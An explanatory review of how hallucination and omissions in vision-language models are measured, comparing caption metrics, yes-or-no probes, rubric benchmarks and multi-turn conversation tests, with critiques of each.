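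One of those checks, CHAIR, searches a caption for the names of objects and reports what share of them are missing from the image. Because it matches only words, it counted customers as invented people when a model wrote that a fruit display was appealing to customers. In *THRONE*, Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) had language models read the descriptions instead. Each vision-language model described 5,000 photographs from COCO, a collection labelled for 80 kinds of object. For each kind, three small language models read the description and each answered three versions of a question about whether the image contained that object. An answer counted only if all nine agreed. People who checked a sample estimated that 96% of THRONE's judgements of hallucination were correct, compared with 91% of CHAIR's.

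Across 11 models, POPE and THRONE had a rank correlation of only 0.2. It rose to 0.4 when Kaul and colleagues asked POPE's question about all 80 kinds of object in every image instead of a small sample. They write in their abstract that the two sorts of hallucination are "often anti-correlated", which is a stronger claim than these positive correlations support. With 11 models, a correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7.

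Two versions of one model show that the tests can give opposite results. On POPE, LLaVA-v1.3 said yes to 98% of the objects that were present, but also to so many absent ones that only 58% of its yes answers were right. Its successor, LLaVA-v1.5, raised that figure to 82%. But in free descriptions, the share of mentioned objects that were really there (averaged over the 80 kinds) fell from 80% with v1.3 to 70% with v1.5. POPE had partly measured a tendency to say yes, which doesn't matter when the model isn't answering yes-or-no questions.

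Kaul and colleagues then trained LLaVA-v1.5 to list present and absent objects before replying. The share of objects in its descriptions that were actually in the image rose from 70% to 86%, but its overall POPE score barely reflected this improvement, rising from 86.1 to 86.7.

### Models that deny their own inventions

A model may mention a dining table when describing a living room, then answer "No" when asked whether the image contains one. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) gives this example and suggests that models can rely more on associations learned from training text when writing long captions, and more on the image when answering a direct question.

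Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, measured how often this happens. LLaVA-1.5 described 500 photographs, and 49.0% of its captions contained at least one invented object. The researchers then asked the model about each invented object and deleted those it said were absent. This reduced the share of captions with an invented object to 36.0%, and the share of invented objects among all objects mentioned from 14.3% to 9.3%. The second drop implies that the model denied nearly four in ten of the objects it had invented.

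A model that always answered no would have denied every invented object, so this result alone doesn't prove that LLaVA-1.5 could tell the objects were absent. But in Kaul and colleagues' POPE test, it answered yes for 91% of the objects that were present, so a general bias toward no can't explain much of the result. LLaVA-1.5 also confirmed about six in ten of the objects it had invented. Those errors probably come from misreading the image, and a yes-or-no test could catch them if it included a question about the invented object.

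### The same comparison on newer models

In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) ran both kinds of test on newer small models. Six were diffusion models, which fill in a whole reply over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Each model answered POPE's questions and described 500 photographs, and the researchers marked the descriptions with CHAIR.

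Ten models have results on both tests, but it is safer to leave out LLaVA-1.5 because its POPE figures are far below those that Kaul and colleagues and Chen and colleagues report for the same model. For the other nine, the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.40. The table shows six of these nine, with POPE accuracy averaged over its three sets of questions.

| | POPE accuracy | Place | Invented objects in descriptions | Place |
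|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 90.1% | 1 | 12.6% | 2 |
| LLaVA-Next | 87.9% | 2 | 14.5% | 4 |
| Dimple | 86.6% | 3 | 19.6% | 8 |
| Dream-VL | 85.7% | 5 | 11.7% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.0% | 8 | 14.0% | 3 |
| MMaDA | 78.5% | 9 | 19.8% | 9 |

Qwen2.5-VL does poorly on POPE partly because it is cautious. On the easiest set of questions, it never said yes to an absent object but said no to a third of the objects that were present. POPE counts those answers as errors, whereas CHAIR ignores objects that a caption leaves out. Caution explains only a little of the disagreement, since ranking the models by the share of their yes answers that were right raises the correlation to just 0.48. Some of the rest may be due to chance, because six of the nine models are within three points of each other on POPE.

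Larger models are even closer together on yes-or-no questions. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from OpenAI and Google on 900 yes-or-no questions and 1,270 open ones. Hallucination rates ranged from 19.9% to 22.2% on the yes-or-no questions and from 28.8% (GPT-5) to 44.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) on the open ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of rates is 0.21. Noise in the yes-or-no order could explain most of the disagreement, because each yes-or-no rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

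The open questions clearly separated the two companies' models, with all three GPT-5 versions scoring between 28% and 33% and all four Gemini models between 40% and 45%. However, Zhou and colleagues warn that their automatic check flags longer replies more often, and that marking claim by claim suggests Gemini invents little more than GPT does. The two formats also used different questions, and the open ones didn't ask for long descriptions.

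POPE itself has contained wrong labels. *Mask What Matters* (2026) therefore uses a corrected version, RePOPE, which also removes ambiguous questions.

### Things the model leaves out

CHAIR penalizes captions for inventing objects but not for omitting them, so a model can score well by saying little. Kaul and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score by naming one real object in the whole test and describing every other image as "A natural scene". Real models can benefit from this flaw too. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) notes that cautious captions can score well on CHAIR while leaving out many of the objects in the picture.

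Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *What Is a Good Caption?*, count omissions separately. Annotators checked one kind of fact in each of nearly 11,000 images and videos, such as an object's colour, the text on a sign or the camera angle. GPT-4 Turbo then marked whether a model's caption gave that fact correctly, gave it wrongly or didn't mention it. This leads to two scores:

precision = correct / (correct + wrong)

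recall = correct / (correct + wrong + not mentioned)

Suppose 100 images each contain a sign. A model mentions the text on 60 of them and reads 54 correctly. Its precision is 90%, but its recall is 54%.

Liu, Xie and colleagues also turned the recorded facts into direct questions. They use "know but cannot tell" for cases where a model answers the question correctly but leaves the fact out of its caption, and they report a significant gap between answering and captioning. "Cannot" may be too strong, because a model could have read a sign correctly and left it out as a minor detail. Either way, a user who needed the sign's text wouldn't find it in the caption but would get it by asking.

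### Ten checks per image

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, check about ten facts in every image. They presented the benchmark at ICML, a large machine learning conference. Its 1,038 images are deliberately full of detail and include documents, charts, screenshots, puzzles, scientific diagrams, artworks and busy photographs. The researchers made the rubrics in four steps:

1. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and ByteDance's Seed-1.8 each describe the image. The models then compare the descriptions with the image, rank them and rewrite them, for at most two rounds.
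2. If the models don't agree on a best description, the researchers discard the image. If they do, a person checks the description, which becomes the reference. References average 770 words.
3. Gemini 3 Pro uses the image and the reference to write a few essential items, usually three to five, which any good description should satisfy.
4. Gemini 3 Pro compares the reference with a collection of other models' replies and turns common or serious mistakes into detail items.

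The checklists contain 10,718 items, of which 4,053 are essential and 6,665 are details. For a photograph of a vegetable display, the essential items require the description to mention vegetables, say they are on shelves or racks, and name some of the kinds. The detail items include the number of shelves (four), the broccoli in the bottom-left corner, and a requirement that the description not mention people.

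The language model GPT-OSS-120B marks each item true or false. It sees the description and the rubric but not the image. The score for one image is

score = G × (detail items satisfied / all detail items),

where G is 1 if every essential item is true and 0 otherwise. A description that satisfies eight of ten detail items scores 80%, or nothing if it fails a single essential item.

Even a small error rate lowers the score substantially under this rule, as it does over the four passes of circular evaluation. A model that gets each of four essential items right 95% of the time, independently of the others, gets all four right only 81% of the time. If it also satisfies 85% of the detail items, its expected score is about 69%.

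### What the scores mean

The best of the 25 models, Seed-2.0-Lite, scored 70.07%, just ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash with 69.88%. The standard error of each is about one point, so their order is uncertain. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 12.59%. The table compares the share of essential items that each model got right with the share of images on which it got all of them right. The fourth column gives the pass rate expected if errors were independent and each image had 3.9 essential items, the benchmark's average.

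| | Score | Essential items right | Expected pass rate | Actual pass rate | Detail items right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 70.1% | 95.6% | 84% | 82.9% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.9% | 95.5% | 84% | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 61.6% | 93.6% | 77% | 78.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 93.6% | 77% | 79.6% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 12.6% | 70.0% | 25% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
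| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.4% | 65.0% | 19% | 26.2% | 30.7% |

The strong models pass about as often as they would if their errors on individual items were independent. The weak ones pass more often than that, presumably because their mistakes cluster in the hardest images. The table therefore gives no evidence that models have special trouble combining facts, although Wei and colleagues interpret the difference between item accuracy and pass rate, which they call the "Reliability Gap", as a systematic failure to get all the facts right together. The errors are still a practical problem, since even the best models get something essential wrong in about one image in six.

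The rule also makes weak models look worse than most readers would guess from the score. GPT-4o got 70% of the essential items right but scored zero under the rule on about two thirds of the images.

The zero rule hardly changes the ranking. Ranking the models by detail items alone gives a correlation of 0.98 with the full score. GPT-5.5 moves most, from 15th place to 11th, because it is better at essential facts than at details. The rule mainly spreads the models' scores further apart.

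Screenshots of desktop and mobile interfaces are among the hardest images. Wei and colleagues write that almost all models struggle most with them, but only 15 of the 25 models score lowest on screenshots among the seven image categories. GPT-5.4 is one of the exceptions, and it has the highest screenshot score of any model (62.6%, compared with 59.1% for Seed-2.0-Lite), though it ranks ninth overall. On natural photographs, GPT-5.4 scores 60.4% and Seed-2.0-Lite scores 79.2%. Someone choosing a model to operate a computer might therefore prefer GPT-5.4, despite its lower overall score.

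### Agreement with human votes

Wei and colleagues report that PerceptionRubrics ranks five models (GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.6, MiMo-V2.5, Qwen3-VL-235B and GPT-4o) in the same order as arena voters do, a rank correlation of 1.0. Five models have 120 possible orders, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But the models' scores range widely, from 12.6% to 60.8%, and MMMU also matched Chatbot Arena's order for five models of very different strength.

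More models could have been compared. Arena listed 94 on its image leaderboard in February 2026, and Wei and colleagues tested 25. CodeSOTA's copy of the leaderboard scores the "thinking" version of Kimi-K2.5 at 1246 and Qwen3.5-397B at 1237, but PerceptionRubrics puts Qwen3.5-397B ahead by 11 points. This is weak evidence of a conflict, because a nine-point arena lead means winning only about 51% of votes, but pairs like this would have been a harder test than GPT-5.4 against GPT-4o.

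The two benchmarks that did worse in the comparison, DOCCI and DetailCaps, are captioning tests. Wei and colleagues did not include a multiple-choice test, so their result supports rubrics over older ways of marking captions but doesn't show that rubrics predict votes better than multiple-choice scores do.

### When one mistake should cost everything

Wei and colleagues justify the zero rule by arguing that a single wrong digit can make a whole description of a financial table useless. In a conversation, later replies may also build on the mistake. But a blind person who wants to know roughly what a holiday photograph shows would still benefit from a description with three of the four essential facts. For that use, the share of checklist items satisfied is a better score.

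The rule also counts an item as false whether the description contradicts it or just doesn't mention it. One detail item for a screenshot of a programmer's desktop requires the number 28 on the calendar icon. A helpful description could leave that out, and a user who asked about the program on the screen would probably prefer that it did. Liu, Xie and colleagues' three-way marking would at least show whether the model had misread the number or skipped it.

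By contrast, a model often loses no points for inventing something. A detail item can penalize a particular false claim, such as that there are people in the vegetable photograph, but usually only because another model had already made that mistake. If a model invents a dog that no rubric item mentions, it loses no points. THRONE would detect the dog, because it checks for all 80 kinds of object on its list, but it would miss an invented lamp or price tag, which aren't on the list.

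Long descriptions have an advantage under these rules because extra detail can satisfy more items and seldom causes a description to fail one. Wei and colleagues argue that length doesn't bias the results because its correlation with scores was near zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro's descriptions (−0.08) and weak for Kimi-K2.6's (0.17). But each correlation was measured across one model's descriptions of different images. Crowded images need longer descriptions and are harder to describe correctly, which could hide a benefit from length. A better test would compare short and long descriptions of the same images by the same model.

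Marking errors also matter more when one failed item fails the whole description. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of correct essential items, a perfect description would pass a four-item check only 92% of the time. Replacing GPT-OSS-120B with GPT-5.5 as the judge raised scores by about six points. The three models tested stayed in the same order, but their original scores were far apart (70%, 52% and 36%), so only a very different judge could have changed it.

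### References written by models

Models largely wrote the references, so the scoring could favour descriptions that resemble their own. Newer versions of those models took the top three places, and Gemini 3 Pro, one of the original models, came fourth. These four may simply be the best models. Seed-1.8, which also helped write the references, came only 12th, so taking part didn't guarantee a high score.

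Human checkers are better at removing false statements than at noticing what a polished 770-word description has left out. The annotators noticed, for example, that a reference had described the dust behind a racing car as part of its bodywork. If all three models overlooked something, it would probably never become a rubric item, because the instructions for essential items require each fact to appear in both the image and the reference.

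Discarding images on which the models disagreed may have removed some of the hardest images, where a test would have been most informative. The detail items may also become outdated quickly. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) warns that tests built from models' output take on the characteristics of those models and become less useful as newer models replace them.

Researchers could measure these effects by having people write references and rubrics for a sample of the images without seeing the models' versions, then scoring the same descriptions against both sets. *RubricBench*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, provides 1,147 pairs of replies for a similar check of how well model-written rubrics meet human standards.

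## Conversations that run over several turns

People often follow up on what a model has just told them. In the accounts example, a user might ask for the long-term debt in 2015 and then ask what it would be after a 10% rise. If the model misread the column and first replied 16,152, its second answer would be 17,767 instead of 21,186, even with correct arithmetic. A test that asks each question separately would miss this error.

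In a conversation, the user can also challenge a reply, and the model can ask for missing information or say that the image doesn't show the answer. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) took 653 questions about images from Korean online communities and rewrote each one to state what the user had left out. This raised scores by up to 22 points, and small models gained the most. A model could get some of that information by asking the user. A multiple-choice test gives no credit for asking, and its options often reveal what the user wants to know.

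### Dialogues written in advance

*ConvBench* (Liu, Ying et al., 2024) contains 577 conversations with three fixed requests each. The first is about what is in the image, the second requires reasoning about the image, and the third is a creative task. GPT-4V drafted a reference reply to every request, and people corrected the drafts. A language model then compared the tested model's replies with the references. GPT-4V's replies won 38.5%, 39.3% and 37.6% of the comparisons on the three turns, while Qwen-VL-Chat's won 16.3%, 18.4% and 9.2%. Qwen-VL-Chat may have done worse on the last turn because the task was creative, not because the conversation was longer.

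To trace errors, the researchers replaced each model's first reply with the reference reply and let the model continue. The win rate on the second turn rose by an average of 11.2 percentage points. LLaVA-1.5-13B went from 18.0% to 32.8%, and GPT-4V from 39.3% to 47.3%. Some of this gain may be artificial, because the judge read the whole conversation and a perfect first reply could have led it to judge the second more favorably.

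*MMDU* (Liu, Chu and colleagues, 2024) uses much longer conversations, with 15 turns on average and between 2 and 20 images. GPT-4o wrote questions and answers about related images from Wikipedia, and experts corrected the 110 conversations that they kept. GPT-4o also scored the models' replies for accuracy, richness, creativity and three other qualities. It gave its own replies 70.2 out of 100, Claude 3 Opus 62.6 and the best downloadable model 42.8. When Claude 3 Opus was the judge, GPT-4o's lead over Claude shrank from 7.6 points to 3.2. The published scores are averages over all turns, so they can't show whether models get worse as a conversation goes on.

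A model can improve greatly on a conversation benchmark while its multiple-choice scores barely change. After training on 45,000 conversations similar to those in MMDU, InternLM-XComposer2 rose from 35.6 to 50.1 on MMDU but gained only 0.4 points on MMBench, 0.5 on MMMU and 1.1 on MMStar. However, GPT-4o, which also judges MMDU, wrote the training conversations and was told to make each answer 500 words long. Part of the MMDU gain therefore probably comes from longer replies in the judge's own style.

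*MultiVerse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 647 conversations, nearly all with four turns, about charts, mathematics, code and other subjects. GPT-4o marked each reply against a checklist and rated its quality, and the score is the product of the two. A reply that satisfies 70% of the checklist and gets 7 out of 10 for quality scores 49. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, and it averaged 49.6. The abstract calls this a 50% success rate, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4o failed half the time.

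In the main test, the researchers supplied the script's correct replies as the history, whatever the model itself had answered earlier.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 4 | Place on turn 1 | Place on turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.1 | 46.2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 49.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 45.0 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.1 | 50.6 | 4 | 1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9.1 | 31.8 | 18 | 16 |
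| Average of 18 models | 30.4 | 40.1 | | |

Scores rose even though GPT-4o was instructed to make each question harder than the last. The supplied replies contain correct facts about the image and also give the model examples of the kind of answer that scores well with the judge. The rankings on the first and last turns correlate at 0.91, but by the last turn the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL overtakes the version ten times its size.

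Scores were much lower when the models had to continue from their own replies instead of the supplied history. Lee and colleagues report the largest drop, 44.64%, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. This is presumably a relative drop, which would take its average from 47.95 with the supplied history to about 27, since a drop of 44.64 points would have left it at about 3. Lee and colleagues suspect that the drop occurred because the model's style differs from GPT-4o's, but its own earlier mistakes could also have contributed.

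Scripted conversations are limited because the user's lines stay the same whatever the model replies. If the model asks what the user means, the next line doesn't answer. If it misreads a chart, the user carries on as though it had read the chart correctly. Replacing the model's replies with correct ones makes the conversation coherent again, but it also removes the model's errors, so the test no longer shows how the model deals with them.

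### How an early mistake spreads

In *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured how a mistake earlier in a conversation affects a model's later answer. They took questions about photographs and had ChatGPT invent a wrong answer to each, then write a detailed description of the photograph that fitted the wrong answer. They inserted this description into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, then asked the model the question with the photograph still available. They built 4,973 such conversations and also asked each question alone, after a true description, and after an unrelated exchange.

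| | Question alone | After a true description | After an unrelated exchange | After a false description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2% | 89.3% | 65.4% | 15.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.9% | 87.8% | 74.6% | 20.0% |
| CogVLM | 75.2% | 93.2% | 74.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4V | 60.5% | not reported | not reported | 52.0% |

All 15 downloadable models lost at least 31 points after a false description when they were told to answer in a word or short phrase. Without that instruction, the smallest loss was 20 points. An unrelated exchange did little harm, so most of the loss must come from the false content. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the answer planted by the false description to 78% of the questions it had answered correctly when they were asked on their own.

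GPT-4V's net loss of 8.5 points understates how often the description misled it. It no longer gave the right answer to 27.7% of the questions it had answered correctly when they were asked alone, which lowered its score by 16.8 points. It gained about half of that back on other questions, possibly because it had refused to answer around 12% of the questions when they were asked alone.

The same reliance on earlier text is useful when the text is right. Let a be the chance that an earlier description gives the relevant fact correctly. LLaVA-1.5-7B's expected accuracy is then

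89.3a + 15.0(1 − a),

which exceeds its 71.2% for the question alone if a is above about 0.76. This assumes that description errors are spread evenly over the questions. In practice they probably fall more often on facts that the model would have got wrong anyway, so an earlier description may help even when it is less accurate than that. The calculation also explains how a supplied history can raise scores in MultiVerse while a false one ruins them here.

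Planted mistakes are a harsher test than most real ones, because the next question is always about the mistake. But in a small pilot study, Zhong and colleagues used mistakes that GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 had made themselves. When asked questions that they could answer correctly without the earlier conversation, the models repeated the earlier mistake in more than 59% of their answers.

The researchers also tried a partial remedy that needs no training. The model calculates its next word twice, once from the whole conversation and once from only the image and the latest question, and blends the two results. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy after a false description from 15.0% to 32.8%, less than half its accuracy on the question alone.

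### An examiner that reacts to the replies

A newer test lets the conversation depend on what the model replies. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, used a language model such as GPT-4o as an examiner. It receives a list of the objects in a photograph, with their properties and positions, and invents a user with a goal, such as a visually impaired person looking for a restaurant's restroom. At each turn, it chooses one of four kinds of question:

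- a regular question about something in the picture
- a follow-up on the model's previous reply
- a question about whether a plausible but absent object is there
- a question with a false premise, such as what a man is using to eat a cake when there is no man

People checked the replies of several models for hallucinations. In InternVL3-8B's replies to the examiner, 26.6% of sentences contained one, compared with 15.0% when the model simply described the image. With a simpler simulated user, given only example conversations to imitate, the rate was 6.4%. The error rate therefore depends on what the user asks, and having several turns doesn't raise it by itself. False-premise questions had the highest error rate of the four kinds. When the examiner pressed them with follow-ups, models also sometimes gave up a correct answer about a colour or other property.

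Li and colleagues then turned claims from the conversations into yes-or-no questions for the same models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 66.9% of them when asked directly and on 58.4% in conversation. For InternVL3-8B, the figures were 61.7% and 58.5%. These gaps are small compared with those on multiple-choice tests, but the model judges the same facts about the same image in both cases.

The closest newer check on snowballing compared five small downloadable models with and without access to the earlier turns. Without the earlier turns, about 21% to 25% of the objects the models mentioned matched nothing on the list. With them, the rate began near 26%, rose to between 30% and 32% within the first third of the conversation, and then levelled off. This effect is far smaller than the one Zhong and colleagues found, as one would expect when most questions don't concern an earlier mistake. The comparison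 doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would respond to a planted mistake.

Tests of text-only models also find losses after the first turn. *Found in Conversation* (2026) cites an average drop of 39% across fifteen models when the same information arrives over several turns instead of in one prompt. On real patients' conversations, *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports that GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 between the first and third turns, and GPT-4o's from 58.2 to 50.2. The later questions may have been harder, though. *TurnWise* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing a model's reply in a conversation with its own reply to an equivalent single prompt. *ToolTurns* (2026) tests models that use software tools. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up, but the judge didn't see the tool results from earlier requests and may have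 marked some good replies down.

Simulated users make mistakes too. GPT-4o wrote both sides of the 839 original MultiVerse conversations, and reviewers removed 192 of them. Of those removed, 104 could be answered without the image, 65 contained wrong replies and 48 were unnatural, with some overlap. Li and colleagues' examiner writes its questions during the test, so nobody can remove the bad ones first. It also relies on the list of objects, so if the list omits a lamp, the examiner may treat the lamp as absent, and a model that correctly mentions it loses credit.

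An examiner that reacts to answers also asks each model different questions, which makes scores harder to compare. Li and colleagues' main score counts the changes needed to turn a model's claims into the recorded scene, so a model that makes more claims can score worse. On one set of photographs, GPT-5.4 mini ranked below the much older InternVL2-8B. This ranking deserves little weight, because the score's hallucination count had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.33 with the number that people found. Human raters found the conversations more natural than a series of yes-or-no questions or a request for a caption, but only the difference from the yes-or-no questions was statistically significant.

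### Following a user's stated preferences

Users also tell a model what they want, so a good reply depends on the person as well as the image. Gao, Hadfield-Menell and Ma (2026), in *A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models*, tested whether models adapt to these preferences. Each question has a photograph, a stated preference and four possible actions. For example, someone arranging a bookshelf might prefer to sort it by colour or alphabetically. GPT-5 mini wrote the questions, reviewed them and revised the faulty ones. Five people then answered each question, and the researchers kept the questions on which a majority agreed. That left 76 ordinary questions and 36 in which the options refer to lettered boxes drawn around objects in the photograph.

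| | Ordinary questions | Questions with lettered boxes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.1% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 90.8% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.5% | 75.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 80.3% | 63.9% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 43.4% | 47.2% |

Most of the models did well, and the boxes made the task harder for all but the weakest. The order at the top is uncertain because GPT-5 mini led GPT-4.1 by only one question on the second set, and it had also written the test.

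Questions about unusual preferences were mostly easier than questions about common ones. With lettered boxes, GPT-4.1 got all 20 of the unusual ones right but only 11 of the 16 common ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that unusual preferences tend to be more detailed, so a model can pick the right option without much use of the image. Asking the same questions without the images would show how often that happens.

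The test also puts the preference, the question and the options in one prompt, so the model never has to use information from an earlier turn. In a conversational version, the user would mention a nut allergy once, talk about other things for several turns, and then send a photograph of a menu and ask what to order.
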